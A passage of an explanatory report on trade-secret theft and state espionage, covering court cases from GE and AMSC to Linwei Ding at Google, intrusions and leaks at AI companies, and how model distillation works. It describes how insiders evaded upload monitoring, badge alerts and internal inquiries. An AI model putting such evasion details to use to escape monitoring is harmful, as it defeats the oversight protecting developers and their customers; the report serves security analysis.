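Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018, when he arrived to meet Zheng. He and a colleague had four phones between them, and somebody wiped one remotely soon after the arrest. Police also found blank memory cards, a card reader, an empty hard drive, $7,000 in envelopes, and photographs of Zheng's family. One picture showed a handwritten page of questions about GE's fan blades, with a diagram. Belgium extradited Xu that October, and he became the first Chinese intelligence officer to stand trial in the United States after extradition.

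Xu argued that he had wanted only open information. The appeals judges answered that he would then have had no need for an alias, a cover story for Europe or a meeting place where Zheng's colleagues would not see them. Xu also objected to the government's expert witness, James Olson, a former head of counterintelligence at the CIA. Federal rules bar experts from testifying about a defendant's intent, and Olson came close to doing so when he said he had "no question" that Xu's actions were those of an officer conducting espionage. The trial judge told jurors to disregard any opinion of Olson's about intent, and the evidence from Xu's luggage and messages was strong enough without it.

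The jury convicted Xu on all four counts in November 2021. Because the theft had failed, the judge had to estimate the loss Xu had intended to cause GE. Probation officers based their estimate of $65 million to $150 million on the cost of developing an engine. The judge instead assumed that a Chinese competitor would have taken 1 per cent of GE's annual profit from commercial engines for a single year. This gave a deliberately low figure of $50,094,000, which implies an annual profit of about $5 billion. The 20-year sentence combined 15 years for economic espionage with five of the ten years for theft of trade secrets.

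Xu served about a third of his sentence. In November 2024 President Biden granted him and Ji clemency to secure the release of three Americans held in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal*. The Chinese government said that the United States had held at least three of the returned people for "political purposes", the Associated Press (2024) reported.

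### A turbine maker and its supplier's engineer

Sinovel, a wind-turbine maker in Beijing, was already the biggest customer of American Superconductor (AMSC), the Massachusetts company whose secrets it wanted, so it did not need a cover story. AMSC supplied the software and electronics that control the flow of electricity from a turbine to the grid. Sinovel accounted for three-quarters of AMSC's revenue, according to the public broadcaster WGBH (2018).

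Two Sinovel managers recruited Dejan Karabasevic, who headed the automation engineering department at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary. In February 2011 they offered him a six-year contract worth $1.7 million, roughly double his salary. He was already unhappy at AMSC. He wrote in a Skype message, "All of the people who laugh now will stop laughing later."

AMSC had encrypted its software and was fairly sure that nobody at Sinovel could break the encryption. But Karabasevic had access to the source code, the readable version from which programmers build the finished software. On 7 March 2011 he secretly downloaded it from a computer in Wisconsin to one in Austria, according to the Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group for Theft*. He then went to China to adapt it for Sinovel's turbines. Sinovel stopped paying AMSC that month and refused a shipment in April. AMSC's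 quarterly revenue fell from more than $100 million to $9 million.

In June, AMSC's field workers found unauthorised versions of the software running on Sinovel turbines in China, Fox Business reported. Executives considered who had the access, motive and ability to take the code, and who had travelled to China, and narrowed the list to Karabasevic. Investigators then recovered his emails and Skype messages. AMSC had received no alert when its most valuable code was sent across the Atlantic, and discovered the theft because Sinovel used the code on turbines that AMSC's staff could inspect.

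Karabasevic confessed, and an Austrian court convicted him in September 2011. North American Windpower's *Ex-AMSC Engineer Sentenced To Jail For Industrial Espionage* reported a sentence of 12 months in jail, two years of probation and €200,000 in damages, whereas Power Magazine reported three years in prison and $270,000. Both probably describe the same three-year sentence, with two of the years suspended.

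Sinovel also installed turbines in Massachusetts that ran the stolen software, and the American builders helped investigators. At its trial in Wisconsin, the company argued that AMSC had breached its contract, that there was no evidence Karabasevic had taken the code without authorisation, and that AMSC had not protected the code properly. The jury convicted Sinovel in January 2018. The judge found that AMSC had lost more than $550 million and imposed the maximum fine, $1.5 million. Sinovel agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million in restitution, about a tenth of the loss.

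Prosecutors did not charge economic espionage. The Chinese state owned part of Sinovel, and AMSC's chief executive, Daniel McGahn, says AMSC complained to the Chinese government and nothing happened. His account could be evidence that officials tolerated the theft, but it comes from the victim, and no court examined it. Sinovel's commercial motive is enough to explain the theft, since Sinovel had contracts to buy more than $800 million of AMSC's products and services.

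### Radio filters and a state university

The engineers Hao Zhang and Wei Pang planned early on to go into business for themselves, and nobody seems to have recruited them. In 2006 Zhang took a job at Skyworks, an American chip company, and Pang started at its competitor Avago. By October of that year, they and others were working out how to compete with both companies from China, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese Citizen Sentenced For Economic Espionage, Theft Of Trade Secrets, And Conspiracy*.

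The two companies made filters that let a phone pick out one radio band and reject the rest. One type, the film bulk acoustic resonator, uses a very thin film that vibrates at the desired frequency. Avago had spent more than 20 years learning to manufacture it. Zhang and Pang had the access of ordinary engineers. Prosecutors alleged that the group took recipes, source code, specifications, presentations and design layouts, which cover much of what a competitor would need to set up production. They shared the material with each other and with partners in China while still on their employers' payrolls.

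The state was involved through Tianjin University, a public institution. In 2009 the university made both men professors because of their experience and their promise to start a laboratory. It knew about the trade secrets they brought, and guided them as they applied for Chinese patents and set up a shell company in the Cayman Islands. That company and a university subsidiary then formed a joint venture to make the filters. On the scale from ordered to uninvolved, the case falls in between, because a state body rewarded the theft and helped exploit it. The public record contains no sign that an intelligence service took part.

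According to the indictment, Avago learned of the theft in 2011, after patent applications based on its technology appeared and Pang's former supervisor visited the Tianjin laboratory. Applying for patents was risky because it made the stolen secrets public, but Zhang and Pang needed legal rights to the technology to build a business on it.

Prosecutors charged six people, but only Zhang stood trial. American agents arrested him in May 2015 when he flew into the United States. Judge Edward Davila, who heard the case without a jury, convicted him of economic espionage, finding that he knew the business would benefit Chinese state bodies, including the university. In 2020 Davila sentenced him to 18 months in prison, a tenth of the 15-year maximum for a single count, and ordered him to pay $476,835 in restitution.

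### The executive who oversaw the search for himself

A company that trains AI models cannot assume that better vetting and stricter computer security would have stopped these thefts. Peter Williams's employer, Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris, had reason to take both seriously. It finds zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's makers, writes code to exploit them, and sells that code to the United States and its allies for spying. Williams had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the NSA, on a team that checked security products for classified networks. Trenchant kept its sensitive code on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the internet.

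In this case the insider approached the buyer. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), which draws on the facts Williams admitted in court, reports that he opened an anonymous email account as "John Taylor" in April 2022 and wrote to a Russian broker of hacking tools. Zero Day, a site run by the journalist Kim Zetter, identifies the broker as Operation Zero. Over three years Williams sold it eight components under written contracts that included fees for technical support. The contracts were worth more than $4 million, of which he received about $1.3 million.

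Williams was a "super user" who could see all the data, activity and logs on the secure network. The network was air-gapped, which keeps out hackers on the internet, but Williams had physical access. He copied code onto a portable hard drive at Trenchant's offices in Washington and Sydney, moved it to a personal computer, and removed anything that pointed to him or the company.

In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. Williams became general manager that month, and the company put him in charge of the internal inquiry. The inquiry found no breach of the secure network except that a former employee had improperly connected an isolated device to the internet. Trenchant later dismissed a developer it suspected of leaking exploits for the Chrome browser. The developer told the news site TechCrunch that he worked on iPhones and had no access to Chrome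 exploits. Prosecutors said that Williams stood by while the company blamed a subordinate for what Williams himself had done.

Williams kept selling, and in June 2025 he signed another contract, for $500,000. He sent the code just days before meeting FBI agents in July. He told them that the most likely way to steal from the network was for someone with access to copy files to a portable device, the method he had used himself. In August the agents confronted him with their evidence and he confessed.

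Williams's background might have reassured anyone checking it. Money trouble is a standard warning sign in vetting, and his family and lawyer said he was under financial pressure. But Trenchant paid him more than $2.25 million between 2022 and 2025, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. Prosecutors attributed the crimes to a taste for luxury, while his lawyer blamed burnout and poor judgment. Nothing in the case suggests that a vetting interview before 2022 would have caught him. Closer control of portable drives might have, as might a rule requiring a second person to approve each copy. An inquiry run by someone outside Trenchant's management would have had a better chance of finding him.

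Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The US government imposed sanctions over the tools the same day. Williams had estimated that two of the eight components were worth $35 million, and prosecutors asked for that amount in restitution. Zero Day reported that the court later ordered him to pay $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million.

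The Russian state's part in this remains unproved. Operation Zero advertises that it sells to the Russian government, so Williams had good reason to suspect that the code might end up there. But his lawyer pointed out that the broker also had commercial customers, and that prosecutors had no evidence Williams knew or intended that a government would get the code. He argued that they would have brought more serious charges if they had. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, expected governments to respond by demanding stricter personnel security from firms like Williams's employer, but added that secrets sometimes leak wherever the work is done.

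### Chip secrets in Taiwan and South Korea

Chen Li-ming, an engineer at the chipmaker TSMC, left to work in marketing at the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells equipment to chip factories. He then asked former colleagues for details of TSMC's 2-nanometre manufacturing process, its most advanced. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that his new employer wanted to win orders from TSMC for equipment used in that process.

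Chen no longer had access to TSMC's files, but people who trusted him did, and he photographed and copied what they let him see. According to the technology site Parameter, TSMC's internal monitoring detected suspicious patterns of data access. If so, this is the only case here in which the victim's own security systems alerted it to the theft.

On 27 April 2026 Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison. Another employee, Chen Wei-chieh, received six years, and two TSMC engineers received three and two, according to the Taipei Times. The court also imposed a suspended fine of NT$150 million (about $4.8 million) on the Tokyo Electron side, in the first case against a company under Taiwan's National Security Act. The defendants could appeal. Taiwan's law protects "national core key technologies", so the judges could impose heavy sentences without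 finding that a foreign government was involved. Chen's ten-year term is more than six times as long as Zhang's, although Zhang's judge found that a foreign state would benefit.

In South Korea, a former Samsung researcher was sentenced the same month to seven years in prison for leaking memory-chip technology to the Chinese chipmaker CXMT. *Former Researcher Sentenced to Seven Years in Prison* (Lee, 2026) reports that prosecutors had accused Jeon, whom the court identified only by his surname, of working with a former Samsung executive while moving to CXMT. He was one of ten people they indicted. Hiring away a group of colleagues can help a competitor more than any one file, because a manufacturing process takes many specialists to run and each of them remembers a different part.

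### Network intrusion

Hackers can steal from a company without recruiting anyone inside it. They typically trick an employee into opening a malicious message or exploit a flaw in software exposed to the internet. They then collect passwords, move through the network to the servers they want, and send copies of the files out. Because the original files remain in place, the company may not notice the theft for years.

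Recruits and hackers sometimes work together. Evidence at Xu's trial showed that he had insiders at the Chinese site of a French aircraft-engine maker, and that in 2013 he directed one of them to plant malware on the computer of a French employee who often visited. The aim was to get into the company's network in France. In October 2018 American prosecutors charged two of Xu's MSS colleagues, several hackers and two employees of the site. They alleged that one of those employees, who was responsible for the site's computer security, tipped off the others when the authorities warned the company about the malware, and that the hackers then deleted an internet domain that could have led back to them. If that is true, the company, like Trenchant, relied on someone involved in the theft to help catch the thieves.

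In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five officers of the Chinese army's Shanghai-based Unit 61398 with hacking five American companies and a trade union. One victim, Westinghouse, was building nuclear power plants in China with a state-owned partner. According to the indictment, one officer stole Westinghouse's designs for pipes and pipe supports, as well as executives' emails about their dealings with the partner. The officers also allegedly took SolarWorld's pricing and legal strategy while the company was pursuing a trade complaint against Chinese solar manufacturers.

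The other indictment, from December 2018, accused two men of hacking with the MSS's Tianjin bureau as part of a group that security companies call APT10. The group allegedly broke into managed service providers, which run computer systems for other businesses. The hackers could then use the providers' access to reach clients in at least a dozen countries, so even a client that defended its own network well could lose files.

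No court has tested either account. All seven defendants are out of reach in China, and a grand jury hears only the prosecutors' side before it indicts. The Chinese government denied both sets of charges, calling the first a fabrication. The indictments name individuals, dates and victims, so American prosecutors have committed themselves to far more than they would have with a general accusation. But readers have to take largely on trust that a particular officer was at the keyboard, whereas Xu's jury could read messages from the phones police seized when they arrested him.

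### The 2015 commitment

On 25 September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi announced in Washington that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of trade secrets to give its companies a competitive advantage. Obama had signed an order in April allowing sanctions for such theft, and American officials had suggested that summer that they might use it. The wording follows the American distinction between spying for business and spying for national security, so both governments could still hack for national security.

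The promise also covered only theft through computers. It did not forbid inviting an engineer to Nanjing to get information from him, which is what Chen Feng set out to do when he wrote to David Zheng 18 months later.

Some evidence suggests that hacking fell. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published a count of intrusions by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China. Successful break-ins had dropped from dozens a month in 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016. Most of the decline came before the two presidents met, however. FireEye dated it from mid-2014, soon after the indictment of the army officers, and also credited Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces. The agreement may have reinforced a decline that was already under way.

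FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, and the drop in its count may be partly due to hackers hiding better. Its analysts thought the groups had become more focused and calculated, so the value of what the hackers took may have fallen less than the number of break-ins.

Analysts generally hold that commercial hacking moved from army units to the MSS and its contractors, who were more careful. The indictments fit this view, since the defendants in 2014 were soldiers and those in December 2018 allegedly worked with the MSS. Attacking service providers also suits a more careful group, because it reduces contact with the victims' own defences.

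By 2018 American officials were saying that the theft had resumed, or had never stopped. Rob Joyce of the NSA said that November that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement, and the US Trade Representative reached a similar conclusion. CrowdStrike, another security company, had reported attempts on American technology and drug companies within weeks of the announcement. An indictment from November 2017 gives a clearer example. It accused three employees of a Chinese security firm of stealing at least 275 megabytes of data from Trimble, a maker of satellite-positioning equipment, between December 2015 and March 2016. But it did not allege that the men worked for the government, and a private theft would break the agreement only if officials knowingly supported it.

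Most likely, noisy, high-volume hacking fell for two or three years, while a smaller amount of better-targeted theft continued throughout. The fall still spared some potential victims. It also suggests that the Chinese leadership could reduce the army's share of the hacking when it chose to, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all of it was freelance.

### What recurs, and who is missing

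The insiders had to get past little security. Karabasevic, Zhang and Williams took material they could already access through their jobs, and Chen Li-ming asked people who had access. The cases differed more in who made first contact. Xu's colleague approached Zheng and Sinovel approached Karabasevic, but Williams looked for a buyer and Zhang for a sponsor. Training staff to be wary of strangers on LinkedIn may help when an outsider makes first contact, but it does nothing to stop an employee who contacts a buyer.

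Companies usually discovered thefts late, often because the stolen material turned up elsewhere. AMSC's workers found its software on turbines, Avago saw its technology in patent applications, and Williams's tools reached a broker within 30 months after his first sale. AI developers are less likely to discover a theft this way, because someone who steals model weights can run them on private machines that the developer's staff will never see.

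These cases are a biased sample, however. A theft enters the record only if somebody notices it, the victim reports it, and prosecutors can prove it without revealing the secret or their own spies' methods in court. Suppose there are 100 careless thieves and 100 careful ones, and investigators catch half of the careless and one in twenty of the careful. The record will then contain 50 careless thieves and five careful ones, so a reader would conclude that about nine in ten thieves are careless, when only half are. These numbers are invented, but any large gap in detection rates has this effect. Williams, who signed contracts for stolen code during an FBI investigation, is probably not typical of skilled thieves.

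Prosecutors also need a defendant they can arrest. Zhang and Xu were arrested after flying to the United States and Belgium, but most of their co-defendants and colleagues in China have never faced an American judge. Prosecutors also find more of the cases they look for. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran a "China Initiative", which gave priority to cases with a Chinese link, including the prosecution over Micron's memory chips. Earlier prosecutions had also involved China, such as the one over DuPont's white pigment. By contrast, few people would have suspected a Japanese supplier if TSMC's monitoring had missed Chen Li-ming. China may well be behind more of this theft than any other country, but the share of Chinese cases in American courts does not measure by how much.

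## Thefts and intrusions at AI companies

The most thoroughly tested case of theft from an AI developer is that of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whose espionage convictions a judge threw out in August 2026. Public knowledge of other incidents comes mainly from lawsuits, company statements and press reports, which leave much more room for doubt.

### Ding's job and his notes

Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. In particular, he worked on making graphics processors (GPUs) run efficiently for Google and its cloud customers. GPUs are the chips most developers use to train AI models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the job gave him authorised access to confidential documents about the data centres' hardware and software.

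The Wire China, a news site, reported in its account of the trial that Ding kept personal notes in the Notes application on his company MacBook. He also pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the application. On 21 May 2022 he converted 129 of his notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google Drive account. He did the same in each of the next two months, bringing the total to nearly 600 documents.

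The uploads continued until the spring of 2023. Prosecutors identified 105 of the 1,255 documents as trade secrets, sorted them into seven categories, and charged one count of theft and one of espionage for each category.

| Category | What the documents covered |
|---|---|
| 1 | The inner workings of Google's own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), including its instruction sets and the specifications of its four main components |
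| 2 | The design, performance and operation of TPU chips, the machines that hold them and the systems that link those machines |
| 3 | Software that manages TPUs, lets them communicate and gives them work |
| 4 | Google's custom-built GPU machines and systems |
| 5 | Software that lets GPUs communicate and gives them work |
| 6 | A chip component in Google's SmartNIC, a network card that moves large amounts of data with little delay |
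| 7 | The networking software that runs on the SmartNIC |

None of the seven categories includes model weights. Someone with all the documents would know a good deal about how Google builds the machines that train its models, but would still have to get the chips made, assemble thousands of them and train a model. The documents still had commercial value. Reuters reported that some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia.

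### Two companies in China

In August 2020 Ding began talking to a Chinese recruiter, who later put him in touch with six companies, but this did not lead to a job. One company worried that Google's engineers might struggle elsewhere because Google had built so much of its own infrastructure. This may also limit how much Google's documents would help another firm.

The recruiter then introduced Ding to Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing startup. They spoke in May 2022, the month of the first upload. In June, Yuan offered to make Ding chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month. In August, Yuan asked whether Ding knew Google's internal website and could tell Rongshu's software group about it. Ding preferred to wait until he was back in China. He wrote that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. He was partly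 right, since engineers may take their general skills to a new employer, but they may not use a former employer's trade secrets, even from memory.

Ding spent five months in China from October 2022 while still employed by Google, and he and Yuan began planning a supercomputer for training large models. Several investors turned them down, including one who wanted more technical detail than they had given. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that prosecutors told the jury Ding uploaded more Google documents when investors asked for such detail. The timing of those uploads is better evidence of a business motive than anything in the files.

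Ding left Rongshu in April 2023. By the end of May he was acting as chief executive of his own startup, Zhisuan, and had applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme that funds young companies. He gave a Google vice-president as a reference. Prosecutors said that he had set up the email account in the executive's name, and that he downloaded a voice-changing program the day before a scheduled reference call. It is unclear whether the call took place. MiraclePlus accepted Zhisuan and later agreed to invest in it for a 7 per cent stake.

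Ding had little to do with the Chinese state until that autumn. A manager at Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, offered to invest 10 million yuan if the head of MiraclePlus also took part. Ding met officials from a government-backed technology park in Chongqing. When he presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing on 24 November, his slides listed a state-owned supercomputer maker and a government research institute among the prospective customers. One slide described a plan to "replicate and upgrade" the computing platform he had worked on at Google.

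In December he applied to a talent programme in Shanghai's Xuhui district. He promised to help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". He applied about seven months after the last of the main uploads, and that gap later became a serious problem for prosecutors.

### What Google's controls caught

Google had a substantial set of controls. The indictment describes most of them, and The Wire China's account of the trial helps explain why they failed.

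| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Limits on who could open sensitive documents | Ding's job entitled him to open them |
| Identity checks on devices, and two-factor login | He used his own work laptop and account |
| Software that flagged suspicious uploads | Copying text into Notes removed details the software looked for |
| An alert if a badge and a login appeared in different places | An intern swiped Ding's badge in California while he was in China, and Google did not flag the mismatch |
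| Reduced network access for staff visiting China and some other countries | Ding still uploaded files from Google's network while he was in China in December 2023 |
| Confidentiality agreements, training and a ban on conflicting outside work | He did not tell Google about either company |
| Logs of file transfers | They did not stop the uploads, but investigators later used them to find the files |

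The upload software could trigger a warning when a document came straight from an internal folder, because the document carried identifiers of its authors and location. Matt Linton, a member of the Google security team that investigated Ding, testified that copying and pasting removed this information. The software could not distinguish a PDF made from someone's notes from any other PDF.

The amount of monitoring data made Ding's files even harder to spot. Google's tools recorded about six million upload and download events a day. If each file counted as one event, Ding's first batch of 129 files made up about one in every 47,000 events that day.

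The badge failure is harder to excuse because Google had designed an alert for almost exactly this situation. The intern testified that Ding had not told her he was raising money in China. She also said that employees often swiped badges for one another after Google tightened its office-attendance rules in 2023. The stricter rules had therefore made badge records less reliable evidence of where employees were.

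Google did notice one upload, of 66 files that Ding sent to a second personal account on 2 December 2023. Some contained information about other employees, and the security team suspected that he planned to change jobs and take colleagues with him. Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, interviewed him by video at 9 a.m. California time on 8 December. Ding joined from a dark room in China, where it was 1 a.m. He said he had no other job and was not looking for one. Fuller closed the case after Ding signed a statement that he had deleted all confidential material.

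Three weeks later, somebody outside Google told the company about Ding's presentation in Beijing. Investigators searched his network history only after that, and found the earlier uploads. A similar search on 8 December would presumably have found them.

Google suspended Ding's network access within about an hour of the tip but left his laptop working overnight. The next morning he came to the office, deleted thousands of PDF files from the laptop and emptied the trash folder. Google locked the laptop half an hour later. The logs recorded the deletions, and the copies in his personal account survived.

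The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defense official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, called Google's handling of the insider threat "horrific". That seems harsh as a judgment of the upload software, which happened to be poorly suited to Ding's method, but fair as a judgment of the interview, where Google accepted the word of a man who had already broken the rules.

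### The trial and the verdict

Ding's lawyers argued that he had copied notes to remember his own work, and that the documents were not trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports their argument that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents. Some had no confidentiality notice, and some of the information was already public in patents. A defence expert, Steve Novak, thought it very implausible that anyone could replicate Google's system from the 105 documents. The government's experts said that the documents would let Ding skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years.

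The two sets of experts could both be right, because documents may save a competent team years of trial and error even if nobody could build the whole system from them.

The defence also said that Ding had never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded them to anyone, though they showed that he downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023. Copying the files with the required intent is enough for theft of trade secrets, so prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone had benefited.

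On 29 January 2026, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts after about three hours of deliberation. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to overturn the theft verdicts or order a new trial. He wrote that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

At a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the espionage charges go to trial.

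### Why the espionage convictions fell

The dates were the main difficulty with the espionage counts. Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards. The counts required him to have had that intent or knowledge when he took the files.

To link the theft to Chinese state bodies, prosecutors argued that Ding had planned to work with them as early as May 2022, and that his later conduct showed him carrying out the plan. They also argued that his download in December 2023, when he was certainly in touch with such bodies, was part of one continuing crime. At the June hearing, Courthouse News reported, Chhabria asked how that could be the same crime if the theft was complete by April. He also said the government had not told the jury that the December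 download was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said the government could have fixed this with a few sentences at trial.

A few sentences would probably not have been enough. Moving the theft to December would have fixed the problem with the dates, but it would not have addressed Chhabria's August finding that even by December, Ding only wanted to make money from the Chinese government.

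The scheme's clumsiness also counted in Ding's favour. The judge called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, note that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. Disorganisation is modest evidence at best, since a state can recruit clumsy people. But prosecutors had no messages from an intelligence officer to counter it, as they did in the case of Xu Yanjun.

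On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried up to ten years. The length may have to do with immigration law, because a theft conviction generally has much more serious consequences for a non-citizen if the sentence is at least a year.

Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives the fine as $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. The smaller figure is perhaps more likely, because Miller writes for a specialist legal service and Business Today was summarising another outlet's report.

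Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, published in October as the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network. Prosecutors can also appeal the acquittal, though the standard is demanding, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. If they won, a higher court could restore the jury's verdict without a second trial.

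### Engineers who moved to rivals

Most public disputes over departing AI staff are between American companies, with no apparent involvement by a foreign state. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had helped develop its Grok models and had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleged that he had copied confidential files to a personal device and tried to hide the copying, and said he had admitted taking them. A federal judge, Rita Lin, temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

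A month later xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired Li and others to get xAI's secrets. The complaint accused another engineer of sending source code to his own device, and said that a former finance executive knew how xAI built its data centres so quickly. OpenAI denied wrongdoing and called the suit harassment. In February 2026 Lin dismissed the complaint, with permission to amend it, because xAI had not adequately alleged misconduct by OpenAI. As in Ding's case, evidence that an employee took files did not establish that the organisation he was dealing with had requested or used them.

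Companies that supply AI developers have similar disputes. Scale AI, which sells training data, sued its competitor Mercor and a former employee in September 2025, alleging that he had taken more than 100 confidential documents. Mercor said it had no interest in Scale's secrets.

In February 2026, prosecutors in California charged three engineers with taking trade secrets from Google and other technology companies and sending some of them to Iran. The files concerned phone processors, not the machines that train frontier models. Prosecutors alleged that the defendants had photographed computer screens, which upload monitoring cannot detect. The charge was theft of trade secrets, not economic espionage. Even if files reached Iran, that would not by itself show that its government had asked for them.

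### Intruders and accidental leaks

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024, citing people familiar with it. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told staff and the board, but they did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

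They may well have been right, but outsiders cannot check this. After the intrusion, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo to the board saying that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him. He said the memo was part of the reason, and OpenAI said it was not. His warning was about what a state could do, and is not evidence that a state was behind this intrusion.

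Forum posts are worth stealing even if they contain no code, partly because a competitor who learns that an idea failed can avoid spending resources on it.

The clearest state intrusion at a company close to frontier AI was at Microsoft, which trains its own models and was then OpenAI's main cloud provider. In November 2023 hackers guessed the password of an old test account that lacked two-factor login, and used it to reach the email of senior executives and, later, some of the company's source code. Microsoft and the US government attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft said the hackers had first looked for information about themselves. Neither Microsoft nor the government reported that they had taken model weights.

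Later incidents have often involved suppliers or plain mistakes:

- In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret access keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it.
- In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about half a million lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, in a routine software release. The company blamed human error. The release contained no model weights.
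- In spring 2026 Mercor, which had by then become a supplier to several leading developers, confirmed a breach that began with tampered open-source software. Extortionists claimed to have taken terabytes of data.
- In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that members of a private online group had used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. They got in through a contractor's systems. Anthropic said that it was investigating and had no evidence of access beyond those systems.

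No public evidence ties any of these four cases to a state. Two of them ran through another company's systems, which shows that material can leave from places outside the AI company itself. The Mythos users could query the model, which is much less valuable than having a copy of the weights, although a rival can learn something from a model's answers.

### The Megaspeed allegation

In November 2026, unnamed officials alleged that the MSS had recruited an executive linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out computing power. The allegation drew denials, and prosecutors have not charged anyone over it. The officials' evidence is not public.

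American officials had already been investigating whether Megaspeed helped Chinese customers get around export controls. Megaspeed said it followed the law, and Nvidia said its own checks had found no sign of diverted chips. Those statements concern where the chips went and neither prove nor disprove the claim about recruitment. If the claim is true, the MSS gained a source who knew about the chip supply, but not necessarily one with access to any developer's models.

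### Have states stolen model weights?

There is no publicly documented case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model. Weights have leaked in other ways. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared online, and the French developer Mistral confirmed that it was a compressed version of one of its older models, leaked by an employee of a customer with early access. Both developers had already given the weights to outsiders, so neither leak required breaking into their data centres.

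The absence of a known case is some evidence that such thefts are rare. A copy of the weights can be terabytes in size, far larger than Ding's PDFs, so its transfer should be easier to notice. But Google found Ding's first upload in its own logs only after a tip, 19 months later. A developer that discovered a theft of weights might also keep quiet about it, as OpenAI did for more than a year about the intrusion into its forum.

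## Copying a model through its answers

A rival that cannot get a model's weights can still distil it by training its own model, called the student, on the original's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. But American companies have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission, and in September 2026 three US agencies added that the Chinese government probably knew. How much a student can learn from answers alone varies greatly by skill.

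### How a student learns from a teacher

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean set out the standard method in a 2015 paper, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. It relies on the fact that a language model does not pick its next word directly. It first gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, z, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(z(w) / T) ÷ Σ exp(z(v) / T)

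The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The temperature T sets how evenly the model spreads its probability. Suppose the text so far is "The forecast is for". At a temperature of 1, the teacher gives "rain" 0.7, "snow" 0.2 and "sunshine" 0.1. At a temperature of 2, these become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, which gives the less likely words more influence on the student.

The student reads the same text and produces its own probabilities, q. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

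loss = Σ p(w) × log(p(w) / q(w)),

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. If the student gives the three words 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the loss at a temperature of 1 is about 0.13. Hinton and his colleagues usually added a second term that rewards the student for predicting the correct answer. The teacher's probabilities contain more information than the correct answer does, because they also tell the student that snow was a reasonable guess and sunshine a poor one.

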